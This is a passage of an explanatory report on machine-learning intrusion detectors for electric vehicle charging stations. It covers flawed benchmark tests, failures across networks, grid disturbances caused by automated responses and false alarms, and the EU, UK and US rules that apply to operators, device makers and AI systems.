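Older tests can include many normal examples and still consist mostly of attacks. In *Exploring Cybersecurity Issues in 5G Enabled Electric Vehicle Charging Station* (2021), the model was more than 99.9999% accurate at separating normal data from three types of attack. The four classes were about equal in size, so about three-quarters of the test examples were attacks. The model reached this accuracy within five passes through the training data, which suggests that the classes were very easy to tell apart.

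The paper also reports that the model correctly identified 99.99999% of normal examples. One attack class had 450,450 examples. If the normal class was about the same size, a single error would have lowered this figure to 99.9998%, so the extra digits would have no meaning.

### Near-copies in the training data

A test also has to use examples that were not in the detector's training data. This is difficult with network attacks because a flood repeats almost the same packets thousands of times, producing many nearly identical flows. If researchers split the flows at random, near-copies of training examples end up in the test set, and the detector can score well by memorizing those examples. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training data.

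CICEVSE2024 contains many near-identical flows. *Online Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Systems* deleted addresses and some other columns, then removed more than 1.46 million rows that duplicated others in every remaining column. These were over half of the roughly 2.74 million flows from the two setups. Joglekar and colleagues used all 547,854 flows from the real charger and split them at random, so their test set probably contained near-copies of training flows.

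A model that uses the times of flows could also learn when each attack took place instead of what it looks like. The dataset's features include start and end times, and the researchers recorded each attack separately.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) measures the effect of how general network datasets are split into training and test data. With a random split of the popular CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the best F1 score for separating attacks from normal traffic was 99.7%. When Campos instead tested models only on attack campaigns absent from their training data, the best F1 score fell to 59.6%, and the model with that score caught only 47% of the attacks.

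Leakage explains only part of the drop. Some of the test campaigns used attack tools absent from the training data, which made the task harder. The dataset also had wrong labels and badly divided flows. On a corrected version, the best F1 score in the stricter test was 94.9%.

The effect also varies between datasets. On UNSW-NB15, another common dataset, a model tested on separate recordings still distinguished attacks from normal traffic with a balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) of 99.3%. When it also had to identify the type of attack, its balanced accuracy was only 38.2%. A very high score from a random split may therefore be roughly right or badly inflated, and only a stricter test can show which.

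Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all the data from a charging session, including the attacks they simulated from it, on the same side of the train-test split. Their recall of 70.4% is much lower than 99.99%, but it is a more credible estimate. Researchers could run a stricter test on CICEVSE2024 by training on the attacks recorded while the charger was idle and testing on those recorded while it was charging. That test would still involve only one real charger and 14 normal flows recorded during charging.

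### Artificial fingerprints

Simulated attacks can contain a clue that a real attack would not. Joglekar and colleagues created forged messages from half of the normal packets in CICEVSE2024 by altering the last byte of the sender's hardware address and reducing the packet's "time to live" by one. Time to live is a counter that each router lowers when it forwards a packet, so the change imitates a message that has passed through an extra router.

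The researchers do not mention changing the readings inside the forged messages. A detector could find these packets from the counter alone, without learning to recognize false data. A hacked charger that sends false readings over its usual connection would leave the counter unchanged. The researchers also created the forgeries before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the same artificial pattern appeared in both.

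Campos suspects that a similar clue explains a surprising result on CIC-IDS2018, another general network dataset. Some models were relatively good at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that hides malicious code in a web page. The flow data does not include the content of web pages, so the models had probably learned something about how the researchers generated the attack, such as its timing or the length of its connections.

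Combining data from different machines can create another false clue. The detector in *Fuse and Federate*, which uses both network traffic and host events, was 98.91% accurate. But the normal network traffic comes only from the real charger and the host events only from the Raspberry Pi, so a normal example with both has to join records from two machines that were doing different things. An attack example can come entirely from the Raspberry Pi, so the model could score well by learning which machine the traffic came from.

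*Fuse and Federate* lists 2,000 normal network samples, but the published flow files contain only 82. The researchers may have extracted more from the raw recordings or created new ones from existing samples. If they copied samples before splitting the data, copies of the same sample could have leaked between the training and test sets. The ten "charging stations" in their federated test were ten portions of data from this one testbed, so the test did not show how the detector would perform across ten real sites.

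### Borrowed traffic and broad categories

Researchers trained some detectors intended for chargers on data that contains no chargers. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CICEV2023 DDoS attack datasets* page, most studies of flood detection had used general networks, and no flood dataset for charging infrastructure existed before CICEV2023. Researchers therefore used collections such as IoT-23, which covers smart devices, and the CIC-IDS datasets, which cover ordinary computer networks. The three studies in Bean and Manias's survey that did this report accuracies from 98% to 100%.

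Bean and Manias see these results as a sign of what detectors can achieve on networks similar to charging networks. A flood of packets looks much the same on any network, but normal traffic differs, because a charger that sends a heartbeat every few minutes behaves very differently from an office computer. These tests are therefore especially weak evidence about false alarms. Campos's stricter tests also give reason to doubt the results on attacks. When detectors were trained and tested on separate attack campaigns in CIC-IDS2018, the best F1 score was 76.7%, even though they only had to tell attacks from normal traffic.

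Scores also depend on how many categories the detector has to distinguish. Suppose it mistakes half of all stealthy port scans for ordinary port scans. These mistakes count as errors if each type of scan has its own category, but not if the only categories are "normal", "scan" and "flood".

Many published comparisons are misleading because the studies use different numbers of categories. *Fuse and Federate* reached 98.91% with three categories, while the host-event model by Joglekar and colleagues reached 96.6% with 16. The second model may well be the better detector despite its lower score. Other factors also affect scores, since CICEVSE2024's creators reached only 78.87% on host events with five categories.

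Even broad categories can differ between papers. Slowloris is an attack that keeps many slow connections open until a server can accept no more. Bean and Manias count it as a denial-of-service attack, while Joglekar and colleagues group it with scans. For an operator who only wants to know whether something is wrong, the most useful figures are the recall for each attack and the share of normal events that cause an alarm, neither of which depends on how researchers group the attacks.

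### Results on a different network

An operator will normally use a detector on sites that did not supply its training data. Tests on industrial and general networks suggest that performance can fall sharply at such sites. The table gives the best F1 scores that *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* and Campos report for separating attacks from normal traffic.

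| Training data | Test data | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset, industrial devices | Same dataset | 97.2% |
| Edge-IIoTset | Gotham, connected devices | 27.5% |
| Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL-IIoT-2021, industrial control | 13.4% |
| CIC-IDS2017, general network | CIC-IDS2018, general network | 77.6% |
| CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 45.9% |

On the industrial control network, the detectors were about as precise as picking traffic at random. Attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, and only 5% to 7% of the alarms were real. The model with the highest F1 score caught 98% of attacks, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 99% of normal traffic. Its F1 score rose to 53% when the researchers tested it on data with a much larger share of attacks.

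The models relied heavily on broad categories of network port. The category most important to one model appeared in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network, but in less than 0.5% on each of the other networks. An intrusion detector for chargers could fail in the same way if it learned the port or message timing of one manufacturer's equipment.

These tests are somewhat harsher than normal use. To test across datasets, the researchers could use only a common set of features, and one dataset lacked some of those. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) was also limited to seven shared features. The model that did best on a single dataset in that study also did much worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, in either direction.

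Detectors for the networks inside cars show a similar pattern. In *CAN We Trust Your Results* (2026), one method had an F1 score of 99.93% on a dataset from its original evaluation but performed substantially worse on two others. No method was the best on every dataset.

Retraining on local data can help, but not reliably. Retraining with 14,805 labelled examples from the Gotham network raised the F1 score of one of the small industrial detectors from 17% to 64%, but did not improve another's. Retraining also requires labelled attacks, which a new site may not have.

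CICEVSE2024 cannot show how well a charger detector transfers to another site, because all its normal network traffic comes from one charger. The poor results from other kinds of networks are a good reason to test a detector at several sites before relying on it. Charger detectors might not do as badly, because chargers of one model have more predictable traffic than a mixed industrial network.

### Unfamiliar attacks and adaptive attackers

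Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is limited to attacks resembling those in its training data. Campos's results show that this limit can be serious even when the training data includes the same general type of attack. In a test of classifying attacks from separate campaigns in CIC-IDS2017, many of which used unfamiliar tools, a model identified none of the infiltration attacks and only 0.5% of the password-guessing attacks.

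Anomaly detectors should cope better with new kinds of attack. The autoencoder by Bean and Manias flagged every attack flow, but all of those attacks were noisy, so the result does not show whether it would detect a single harmful command. Chen and colleagues chose their model using the same 12 kinds of simulated attack as in the final test, so its recall on a new kind could be lower than 70.4%.

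An attacker who knows about a detector can also change the attack until the detector misses it. The study of small industrial detectors tested this on 100 examples for each of four models. All four were about 95% accurate at first. After the examples were altered, two fell to about 50% and the other two to 6%. The two that fell to 6% had handled traffic from the Gotham network best, so good performance on a new network does not mean that a detector is hard to fool.

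These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice, because the researchers changed the model's input values, not the underlying traffic. Some of the altered examples may be impossible to produce with real packets, and a real attack must still work once disguised. The test was small, and the researchers ran it only once.

The simplest way for an attacker to adapt may not require any knowledge of the model. A scan that tries one port an hour is very different from the rapid scans in CICEVSE2024, and an attacker with a stolen administrator account does not need to scan at all. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could make smaller or more targeted changes to charging requests than the ones they simulated. None of these tests includes an attacker who corrupts the detector through harmful model updates.

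### The case for laboratory benchmarks

Researchers use laboratory data partly because field data is hard to get. Chen and colleagues note that labelled attacks from the field are scarce. An operator cannot reasonably let researchers flood or install backdoors on chargers that customers need. In his thesis, *Enhancing EV charging station security*, Emmanuel Buedi, who helped create CICEVSE2024, lists the lack of attack datasets as one obstacle to better protection and describes the 36 GB dataset as a way to address it.

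A shared dataset also lets researchers compare detectors on the same attacks and check each other's work. Because the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity published its recordings, other researchers could discover how few normal flows and how many duplicates they contain. Researchers could also correct the errors in CIC-IDS2017 because its raw traffic was public. Tests on private data may have the same faults without outsiders being able to find them.

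Comparisons on CICEVSE2024 are less fair than they could be because research teams select flows, group attacks and split the data differently. A fixed split with agreed attack categories would solve much of this. The dataset is already useful for rejecting weak detectors, since a detector that misses a flood attack in the laboratory is unlikely to catch one at a working charging station.

The shortage of attack data is a good reason to simulate attacks, but not to test for false alarms on only eight normal flows, because operators have plenty of normal traffic and could easily record more. Privacy and commercial secrecy may prevent them from publishing it, but they could run a researcher's detector on their own systems and report how many alarms it raised. Months of ordinary charging would give a much better estimate of the false-positive rate, though researchers would still need laboratory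 attacks to estimate recall.

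## What happens when an alarm triggers action

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. If the alarm only adds a line to a log, hardly anyone will notice. If it cuts power to a charger, a driver may be stranded. If it cuts power to thousands of chargers at once, the operator causes the same sudden change in demand as a load-altering attack.

### From a log entry to a fleet shutdown

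The table lists the possible responses from the mildest to the most forceful. The speeds assume that the charger is online.

| Response | Speed | Cost if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Immediate | Storage space | Nothing to undo |
| Alert a person | Minutes to hours before anyone acts | Staff time | Close the alert |
| Demand fresh authentication | Seconds for a charger, about a minute for a driver | A nuisance, or no charging for a driver without a phone signal | Log in again |
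| Limit power | Seconds | Slower charging | Raise the limit |
| Isolate one charger | Seconds | One driver may leave without enough charge | Remote release or a technician's visit |
| Isolate a site | Seconds | Every driver at the site, and lost income | Release the site, then restart its chargers in turn |
| Stop a fleet | Seconds | Thousands of drivers, and a sudden drop in load | Restart gradually |

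An operator can isolate a charger without stopping it from charging, by cutting its data connection and letting it continue at a safe local setting. This blocks further commands from an attacker and leaves the load unchanged, much as the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after they lost contact with the grid operator. It does not help against malicious firmware, which can switch the load without any outside command, so the operator then has to cut the power as well.

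A weak detector is more useful when its alarms trigger mild responses. Chen and colleagues describe detection as decision support, and mention confirming, freezing or escalating a suspicious change to a charging request. Their detector has a false-positive rate of 4.8%, so it would wrongly flag about 2,400 requests a day in the earlier example. Asking those drivers to tap "confirm" on their phones would annoy them, but refusing to charge their cars would probably put the operator out of business.

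Forceful responses are also harder to undo. After a fleet shutdown, most cars are still plugged in and need energy, so restarting all the chargers at once would suddenly add about as much load as the shutdown removed. And if the operator has cut a charger's only data connection, the operator can't send the command to restart it. The operator could keep a separate channel for recovery, or make each isolation expire after a few hours unless someone renews it, although an attacker could then wait for it to expire.

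### How much time each threat allows

| Threat | Time before serious harm | Time for human approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in load | Seconds | No |
| Switching in time with the grid's oscillations | Tens of seconds to minutes | Rarely |
| Overloaded line | Usually minutes, less if the overload is large | Often, if staff are on duty |
| Intruder preparing an attack | Days to weeks | Yes |

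A sudden change in load leaves no time for a person to decide, or for a detector that needs two minutes to collect its data. Containment reserves and load shedding have to deal with an attack that causes one, because they respond directly to grid frequency and don't need an alarm.

A late or badly chosen response can make things worse. Suppose an attacker stops 500 MW of charging and the grid frequency rises. If an operator reacts by shutting down its remaining chargers, it removes more load and pushes the frequency higher. If the attacker has instead added load, cutting that load helps in the first few seconds. A minute later, reserves have made up the shortfall, and the same cut leaves the grid with too much generation.

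Line overloads leave more time to respond, but this helps only if someone is watching. An operator with no night staff might let software act alone in a limited way, for example by freezing all charging limits at their current values until a person has looked at the alarm. A freeze stops further manipulation without changing the load much.

An intrusion leaves operators the most time to respond. The attackers at the Polish heat and power plant were inside its network for a long time before they tried to erase data. An operator that finds a stolen administrator account at this stage can lock it, which takes away the attacker's control without affecting any chargers. Detectors are therefore most useful before an attack on the grid starts, when a person has time to check the alarm and the best response doesn't involve switching any load.

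### When the defence causes the disturbance

Suppose an operator has 20,000 chargers, each delivering 50 kW, and a detector that cuts the power whenever it raises an alarm. The total load is 1,000 MW. If the detector checks every charger at the same moment and wrongly flags 4.8% of them independently, the lost load is

20,000 × 50 kW × 0.048 = 48 MW

Chance makes little difference to this figure. The number of chargers flagged has a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.048 × 0.952), or about 30, so the loss would be between 45 and 51 MW about 95% of the time. In practice the detector would check sessions at different times, which would spread the loss over time.

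A faulty model update or an expired certificate could make the detector flag every charger at once. A mobile network outage could do the same if the operator treats missing messages as suspicious, as the monitoring agents from Málaga do.

| | Chargers stopped | Load lost | Initial rise in frequency on a grid storing 200 GW·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent false alarms | 960 | 48 MW | 0.006 Hz per second |
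| One shared fault | 20,000 | 1,000 MW | 0.125 Hz per second |

The false-positive rate does not show whether a detector's errors are spread out over time or happen all at once. A detector that wrongly flags 960 chargers at every check has an average rate of 4.8%, and so does one that flags none at 20 checks and then nearly all of them at the 21st. The two are about equally bad for drivers, but only the second threatens the grid, because its errors happen at the same time. No published test of charger detectors measures how often errors occur together.

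When many sites follow the same protective rule, the grid can lose a large load, as happened with data centres on 10 July 2024. The event is described in *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. A component failed on a power line, and the line's automatic controls kept trying to reconnect it, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had a rule that moved them to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept them there until someone switched them back. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, most of it at one moment, and 1,260 MW did not return for hours.

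A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in Virginia. A mechanical failure took a power line out of service, and the grid's own protection dealt with it correctly. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, data centres nevertheless disconnected 2,970 MW of load. That raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect, and the total load on the grid fell by about 3,800 MW. The chair of PJM's operating committee thought the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early.

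Neither event caused a blackout. In 2024, the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. In 2026, PJM brought generation and load back within the required balance in nine minutes. But both events happened on the huge Eastern Interconnection. On the British grid at its minimum stored energy of 96 GW·s, losing 1,000 MW of charging would raise the frequency by about 0.26 Hz per second, twice the rate at which relays traditionally disconnected small generators.

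The data centres had no intrusion detectors and were not under attack. The protection at each site worked as designed, but problems arose because hundreds of megawatts of load reacted to the same signal. Automated responses on chargers could fail in the same way, and the 2026 event suggests that operators should also check whether one wave of disconnections could trigger another.

### False alarms that an attacker provokes

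An attacker who knows that an alarm cuts the power can shut down chargers by making them look compromised, without controlling any of them. The flaws in CISA's 2026 advisories would suit this attack because an attacker could pose as real chargers and send obviously malicious messages. If the detector then isolates every charger whose identifier appears in the messages, the real chargers go out of service. This attack is hypothetical, but it needs less skill than writing malicious firmware.

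An attacker could forge messages from a charger to get it switched off. The operator can make this harder by choosing a response that fits the evidence. If strange messages claiming to come from a charger arrive from an unfamiliar network address, the operator can block that connection and leave the charger on. The detector could cut the power only when there is evidence that is difficult to forge from outside, such as a signed reading from a separate meter showing that the charger is drawing too much power.

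Limiting automated responses also helps, for example by letting software isolate at most 20 chargers an hour without approval. An attacker could use up that allowance with decoys before starting the real attack, so a person has to be available when the limit is reached. Attackers can also cause a few harmless false alarms every night until tired staff raise the alarm threshold or turn off the automated response.

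### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

In the best-known case of security software disabling the machines it protects, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors business computers for attacks, on 19 July 2024. Windows machines that received the rules began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

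CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules for one type of activity, which could refer to 21 inputs although the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the sensor read past the end of the list into memory it was not supposed to access, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules before release was also built to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the update.

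CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), those protections did not apply to detection rules, which the company treated as configuration data. It withdrew the faulty rules after 78 minutes, but any Windows machine that had a recent sensor and was online during that time could already have received them. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for rules and given customers more control over when to install them.

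Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave separate instructions for computers that could not stay online long enough to receive the fix. Staff had to boot those computers in safe mode and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

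The case shows what a bad update can do when it reaches every machine within an hour or so. It is not evidence that learned detectors are unreliable, because the faulty rules were separate from CrowdStrike's AI models. Chargers would be harder to recover than office computers because nobody sits in front of them. If each technician could repair ten a day, a team of 100 working five days a week would need four weeks to repair 20,000 crashed chargers.

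Operators can apply the same corrections to charger detectors. A change to an alarm threshold needs the same staged release as a new model, since either could make the detector flag every charger. The detector should also run separately from the software that controls charging, so that the charger can still charge if the detector crashes.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the detector

Some safeguards limit the harm from a wrong decision whoever makes it, whether that is an attacker, an employee or a faulty detector.

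The most direct safeguard is a cap on the load switched per minute. With a cap of 50 MW a minute, stopping the 1,000 MW fleet would take 20 minutes, which gives the grid operator's slower reserves time to adjust. The cap has to count increases and decreases separately, or it would not stop an attacker who overloads lines by shifting load between regions. It also has to run outside the management system, so that an attacker with a stolen administrator account cannot remove it. Dividing the fleet into independent 50 MW segments, each with at most 1,000 of these chargers, would add a second safeguard.

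The British check on smart meter commands is a working example of such a cap. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, part of the rulebook for the metering system, requires energy suppliers to set thresholds for how many commands of each type they expect to send in a given period. If a supplier exceeds a threshold, the Data Communications Company holds the commands until the supplier marks each one "release" or "delete". For critical commands, the threshold is zero per 24 hours unless the supplier has set another. An intruder cannot quickly raise a threshold, because the request needs a digital signature and the Data Communications Company may take up to 72 hours to process it, or 24 hours if it is urgent.

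The cap can hinder recovery. Smart Energy Code Company's *Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident* (2024), a draft proposal, arose from an exercise in which officials rehearsed a major attack. After suspending a supplier's commands, they would need to let a backlog through, but the thresholds would block it. The proposal would allow the thresholds to be raised centrally in exceptional circumstances. That would speed up recovery, but an attacker would also want the power to raise every supplier's threshold at once.

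Random delays spread out a change in load without the need to count commands. The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require them in private chargers at homes and workplaces. These chargers must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or raise or lower the power. They must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds. If the same rule covered the 20,000 fast chargers, a command to stop them all would reduce the load by about 1.7 MW per second on average, instead of 1,000 MW at once.

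Random delays also disrupt an attack that switches load in time with the grid's oscillations. If the grid oscillates once every four seconds, a random delay of up to ten minutes spreads the chargers' switching across 150 oscillations, and most of the effect cancels out.

The British rule has gaps, some of them deliberate. The owner can cancel a delay, and no delay applies while the charger is providing certain paid services that require a quick response to the grid. The operator can also change the maximum delay remotely, so an attacker with access to the management system might be able to shorten it. Malicious firmware could ignore the delay. The rule is meant to stop thousands of chargers from reacting together to a cheap tariff, and its value against attackers is partly a side effect. A later UK government proposal would keep a delay of up to ten minutes for smart appliances where there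 is a risk of them reacting together.

Gradual ramps have a similar effect. If each charger takes five minutes to go from 50 kW to zero, the whole fleet's load changes by 3.3 MW per second. In the two seconds between the top and bottom of a fast grid oscillation, each charger's power could change by only 0.33 kW. NERC recommends agreed ramp rates for large loads that reconnect after a disturbance, and an operator restarting its chargers after a false alarm should follow the same advice. Electrical faults are the exception, because a charger with an overheating cable has to cut the current immediately. Its own sensors should trigger that cut-off, and it should be impossible to trigger over the network.

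Each charger needs a safe setting for when the management system is unreachable or can no longer be trusted. British regulations require a charger to remain able to charge after it loses its connection. A low fixed power limit protects the site's wiring, but it can harm the grid if many chargers switch to it at the same time. If 20,000 chargers dropped from 50 to 20 kW when a mobile network failed, the load would fall by 600 MW. Where the site's electrical connection allows it, a charger should keep charging at the same power at first, then move slowly to the fixed limit.

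### Using vehicles to counter an attack

All these safeguards slow chargers down. Sayed, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023), in *An Electric Vehicle Control Strategy to Mitigate Load Altering Attacks*, propose the opposite, which is to use the fast response of chargers to cancel out an attack. A central controller measures the frequency at each generator, estimates the rest of the grid's condition and calculates

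change in vehicle power = K × estimated state of the grid

where K is a table of numbers that determines how strongly the vehicles at each location respond. The researchers chose K to keep the frequency as steady as possible under the worst disturbance, a method called H-infinity control. The controller needs no intrusion detector, because it reacts to what the grid does and not to the cause.

The simulations covered three attacks on a standard 39-node model of the New England grid. Each attack was 800 MW, or 13% of the model's 6,097 MW load. In the dynamic attack, the attacker keeps adjusting the load in response to the grid's behaviour. The comparison includes power system stabilisers, which are existing controls that damp swings between generators.

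| Attack | With stabilisers only | With vehicle control added |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden increase | Frequency drops with minor swings, then the grid recovers | Effect removed almost at once |
| Switching in time with the grid | Swings of 1 Hz, which trip generators if they last three minutes | Dip of 0.01 Hz, then full recovery |
| Dynamic | Swings of 1.5 Hz, which trip generators at once | Frequency stays within 0.08 Hz of normal |

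The control still worked under less favourable conditions. With no defending vehicles at the attacked nodes, the frequency moved by at most 0.09 Hz. When the defender controlled 25% less load than the attacker, the switching attack moved the frequency by 0.23 Hz, too little to trip generators or start load shedding. Drivers would lose the equivalent of one or two miles of range, and compensating them after a switching or dynamic attack would cost an estimated 2,072 Canadian dollars.

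These results depend on a future in which half of all vehicles are electric. The study assumes about 258,000 public chargers, with 31% in use at an average of 24 kW, which makes 1,920 MW available. At the 10% use that the IEA estimates for Europe, the same chargers would provide about 620 MW, less than the size of the attack, although home chargers could add more. The vehicles must also be able to feed power back into the grid; otherwise, the scheme needs twice as many of them.

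The assumption about timing is harder to accept. Sayed and colleagues tested delays of up to 10 milliseconds, based on how accurately chargers can synchronise their clocks over the internet. But accurate clocks do not make commands arrive sooner, and the network delays that hamper a switching attack would hamper this defence too. A response that arrives half a cycle late strengthens the oscillation it should cancel. The utility also needs an exact model of its grid, and the defending vehicles must be secure, which they are not if the attacker already controls the management system that sends the commands.

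Such a controller would also need an exemption from the random delays and ramps that protect the grid from sudden changes in load. An attacker who took control of it, or a fault in its software, could change the load by hundreds of megawatts within a second. A less ambitious design would use the OCPP 2.1 mode in which each charger measures the frequency itself and adjusts its power according to a preset curve. The response would be less precise, but it would need no fleet-wide command during an attack, and the operator could restrict changes to the curve as tightly as it restricts firmware updates.

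## What laws and standards require

No law in the European Union, Great Britain or the United States sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate for intrusion detectors on chargers. The laws that apply set separate requirements for operators, device makers and, in the EU, certain AI systems. The table summarizes the law as of late 2026.

| Rule | Who it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium-sized and large charging operators | Applies through national laws |
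| Electricity cybersecurity network code (EU) | Operators that a national authority identifies as important to the grid | In force since June 2024; identification takes several years |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of chargers, edge servers and detectors | Reporting since 11 September 2026; product duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Providers and users of certain AI systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
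| Smart charge point regulations (Great Britain) | Sellers of home and workplace chargers | In force since 2022 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Companies that can control 300 MW or more | Still a bill in October 2026 |
| Federal charger standards (US) | States and others that receive federal charger funds | In force since 2023 |
| CIP-015-1 (US) | Owners of important control systems on the bulk grid | Approved in 2025; first deadline in October 2028 |
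| NIST IR 8473 and the guidance on AI in operational technology (US) | Nobody; both are voluntary | Published in 2023 and 2025 |

### Operators in the European Union

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, lists operators of recharging points among the electricity companies it covers. It normally applies to an operator with at least 50 employees, or with both turnover and total assets above €10 million. Smaller operators are mostly exempt, even if their chargers run on the same platform as a large competitor's.

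*From Pwn2Own Automotive* (Li, 2025), an article from the vehicle security company VicOne, summarises the directive as requiring "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risk, including the handling of vulnerabilities. That duty includes detecting incidents, but each operator can choose whether to use a learned detector, fixed rules or staff who read logs. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report within a month.

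The 24-hour reporting period starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. An operator with poor detection may therefore have nothing to report and so look safer in official statistics than a competitor that monitors its chargers well.

The electricity cybersecurity network code, Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, adds stricter duties for companies whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries. It covers charging operators only if a national authority identifies them as "high-impact" or "critical-impact". Those operators must report a serious cyberattack within four hours. The first lists of such companies are provisional, and the companies on them can follow the code voluntarily until the final lists exist.

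Li also cites AFIR, the EU regulation on charging infrastructure, which calls for "the highest level of cybersecurity protection" in communication between vehicles, chargers and the grid. That phrase is in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law that helps courts interpret it but creates no duty by itself.

### Device makers in the European Union

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including chargers, smart meters and edge servers. Its first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities and security incidents faster and more thoroughly (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The first deadline is 24 hours, and Marrs (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*, questions whether businesses can meet it.

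The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. CISA had no reports of exploitation when it published its March 2026 advisories on charging platforms, so those flaws would probably not have had to be reported. The law covers an online platform only if it is part of a product, for example when a manufacturer's charger needs the manufacturer's own cloud service to work.

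The larger duties start on 11 December 2027. New products must then have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold. Manufacturers must also supply security updates for as long as buyers can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. Chargers already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from these product duties unless someone substantially modifies them, so many poorly secured models will remain in car parks well into the 2030s.

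Products must be able to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, which is the information that host-based detectors need.

Companies that sell intrusion detection and prevention systems must also have an outside body assess them before sale, because the law puts them in a class of important products that require this. Smart meter gateways, which connect meters to outside networks, are in a stricter class. The law's essential requirements cover the detector's own security, such as its logins and updates, but do not set a detection rate.

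### When a detector becomes a safety component

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that can switch off chargers fits both descriptions, because it detects intrusions and switching off chargers protects the grid.

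The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give examples that help to distinguish high-risk systems from those that are not. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sorts several of these examples into the two categories.

| Example from the draft guidelines | What happens after a detection | High-risk? |
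|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | The system alerts security staff and is separate from the equipment that controls the grid | No |
| Incident detection to prevent outages | The system warns the control centre, and a person decides | No |
| Anomaly detection for critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | The system supports decisions about those functions | Yes |

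The second and third examples are hard to distinguish, because a person makes the decision in both. The European Commission also describes an anomaly detector whose findings a grid operator checks, and concludes that it has no direct safety function. The distinction seems to depend on the importance of the monitored function, but the draft does not explain how important it must be.

The cybersecurity example depends on the system only alerting people and running independently of the technology that controls physical operations. A detector that automatically cuts power meets neither condition, so it does not match the example. It also comes close to one of the safety functions that McCann FitzGerald lists from the draft, "controlling or limiting possible harm".

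The provider's description of the product could matter a great deal. If the instructions describe a tool that finds stolen accounts and blocks them, its purpose is cybersecurity. If they describe a tool that stops coordinated switching before it disturbs the grid, its purpose is also physical protection, so it is no longer "solely" for cybersecurity.

Careful wording may not be enough to avoid the rules, though. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts that a system can be a safety component either because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The failure test has a firm legal basis because it follows the AI Act's definition, while the cybersecurity exclusion is only in a recital. A detector that could wrongly cut off 1,000 MW of charging could plausibly meet the failure test.

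On this reading, the classification depends on what the detector is able to do.

| Detector's power | Likely status at a designated critical entity |
|---|---|
| Alerts staff | Not high-risk |
| Locks an account or blocks a connection while charging continues | Probably not high-risk |
| Cuts power at one charger | Unclear |
| Cuts power at many chargers to protect the grid | Probably high-risk |

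Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", which a national authority designates under a separate EU directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald points out that the same system is outside the rule when any other company uses it. The directive's list of electricity businesses includes suppliers, grid operators and demand-response providers, but it has no category for charging operators. A utility with 500 chargers could therefore face the high-risk rules for a detector that a charging company with 20,000 chargers uses without them. This makes little sense for protecting the grid, because the larger fleet can cause a larger disturbance.

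A detector built into a charger might be high-risk by another route. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that a Commission document on AI in wireless equipment treats cybersecurity components as safety components under product law. Many chargers have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile connection. The exclusion in Recital 55 would not apply here because it concerns critical infrastructure. But this route applies only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body, and many wireless products do not.

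### The new dates and what high-risk status requires

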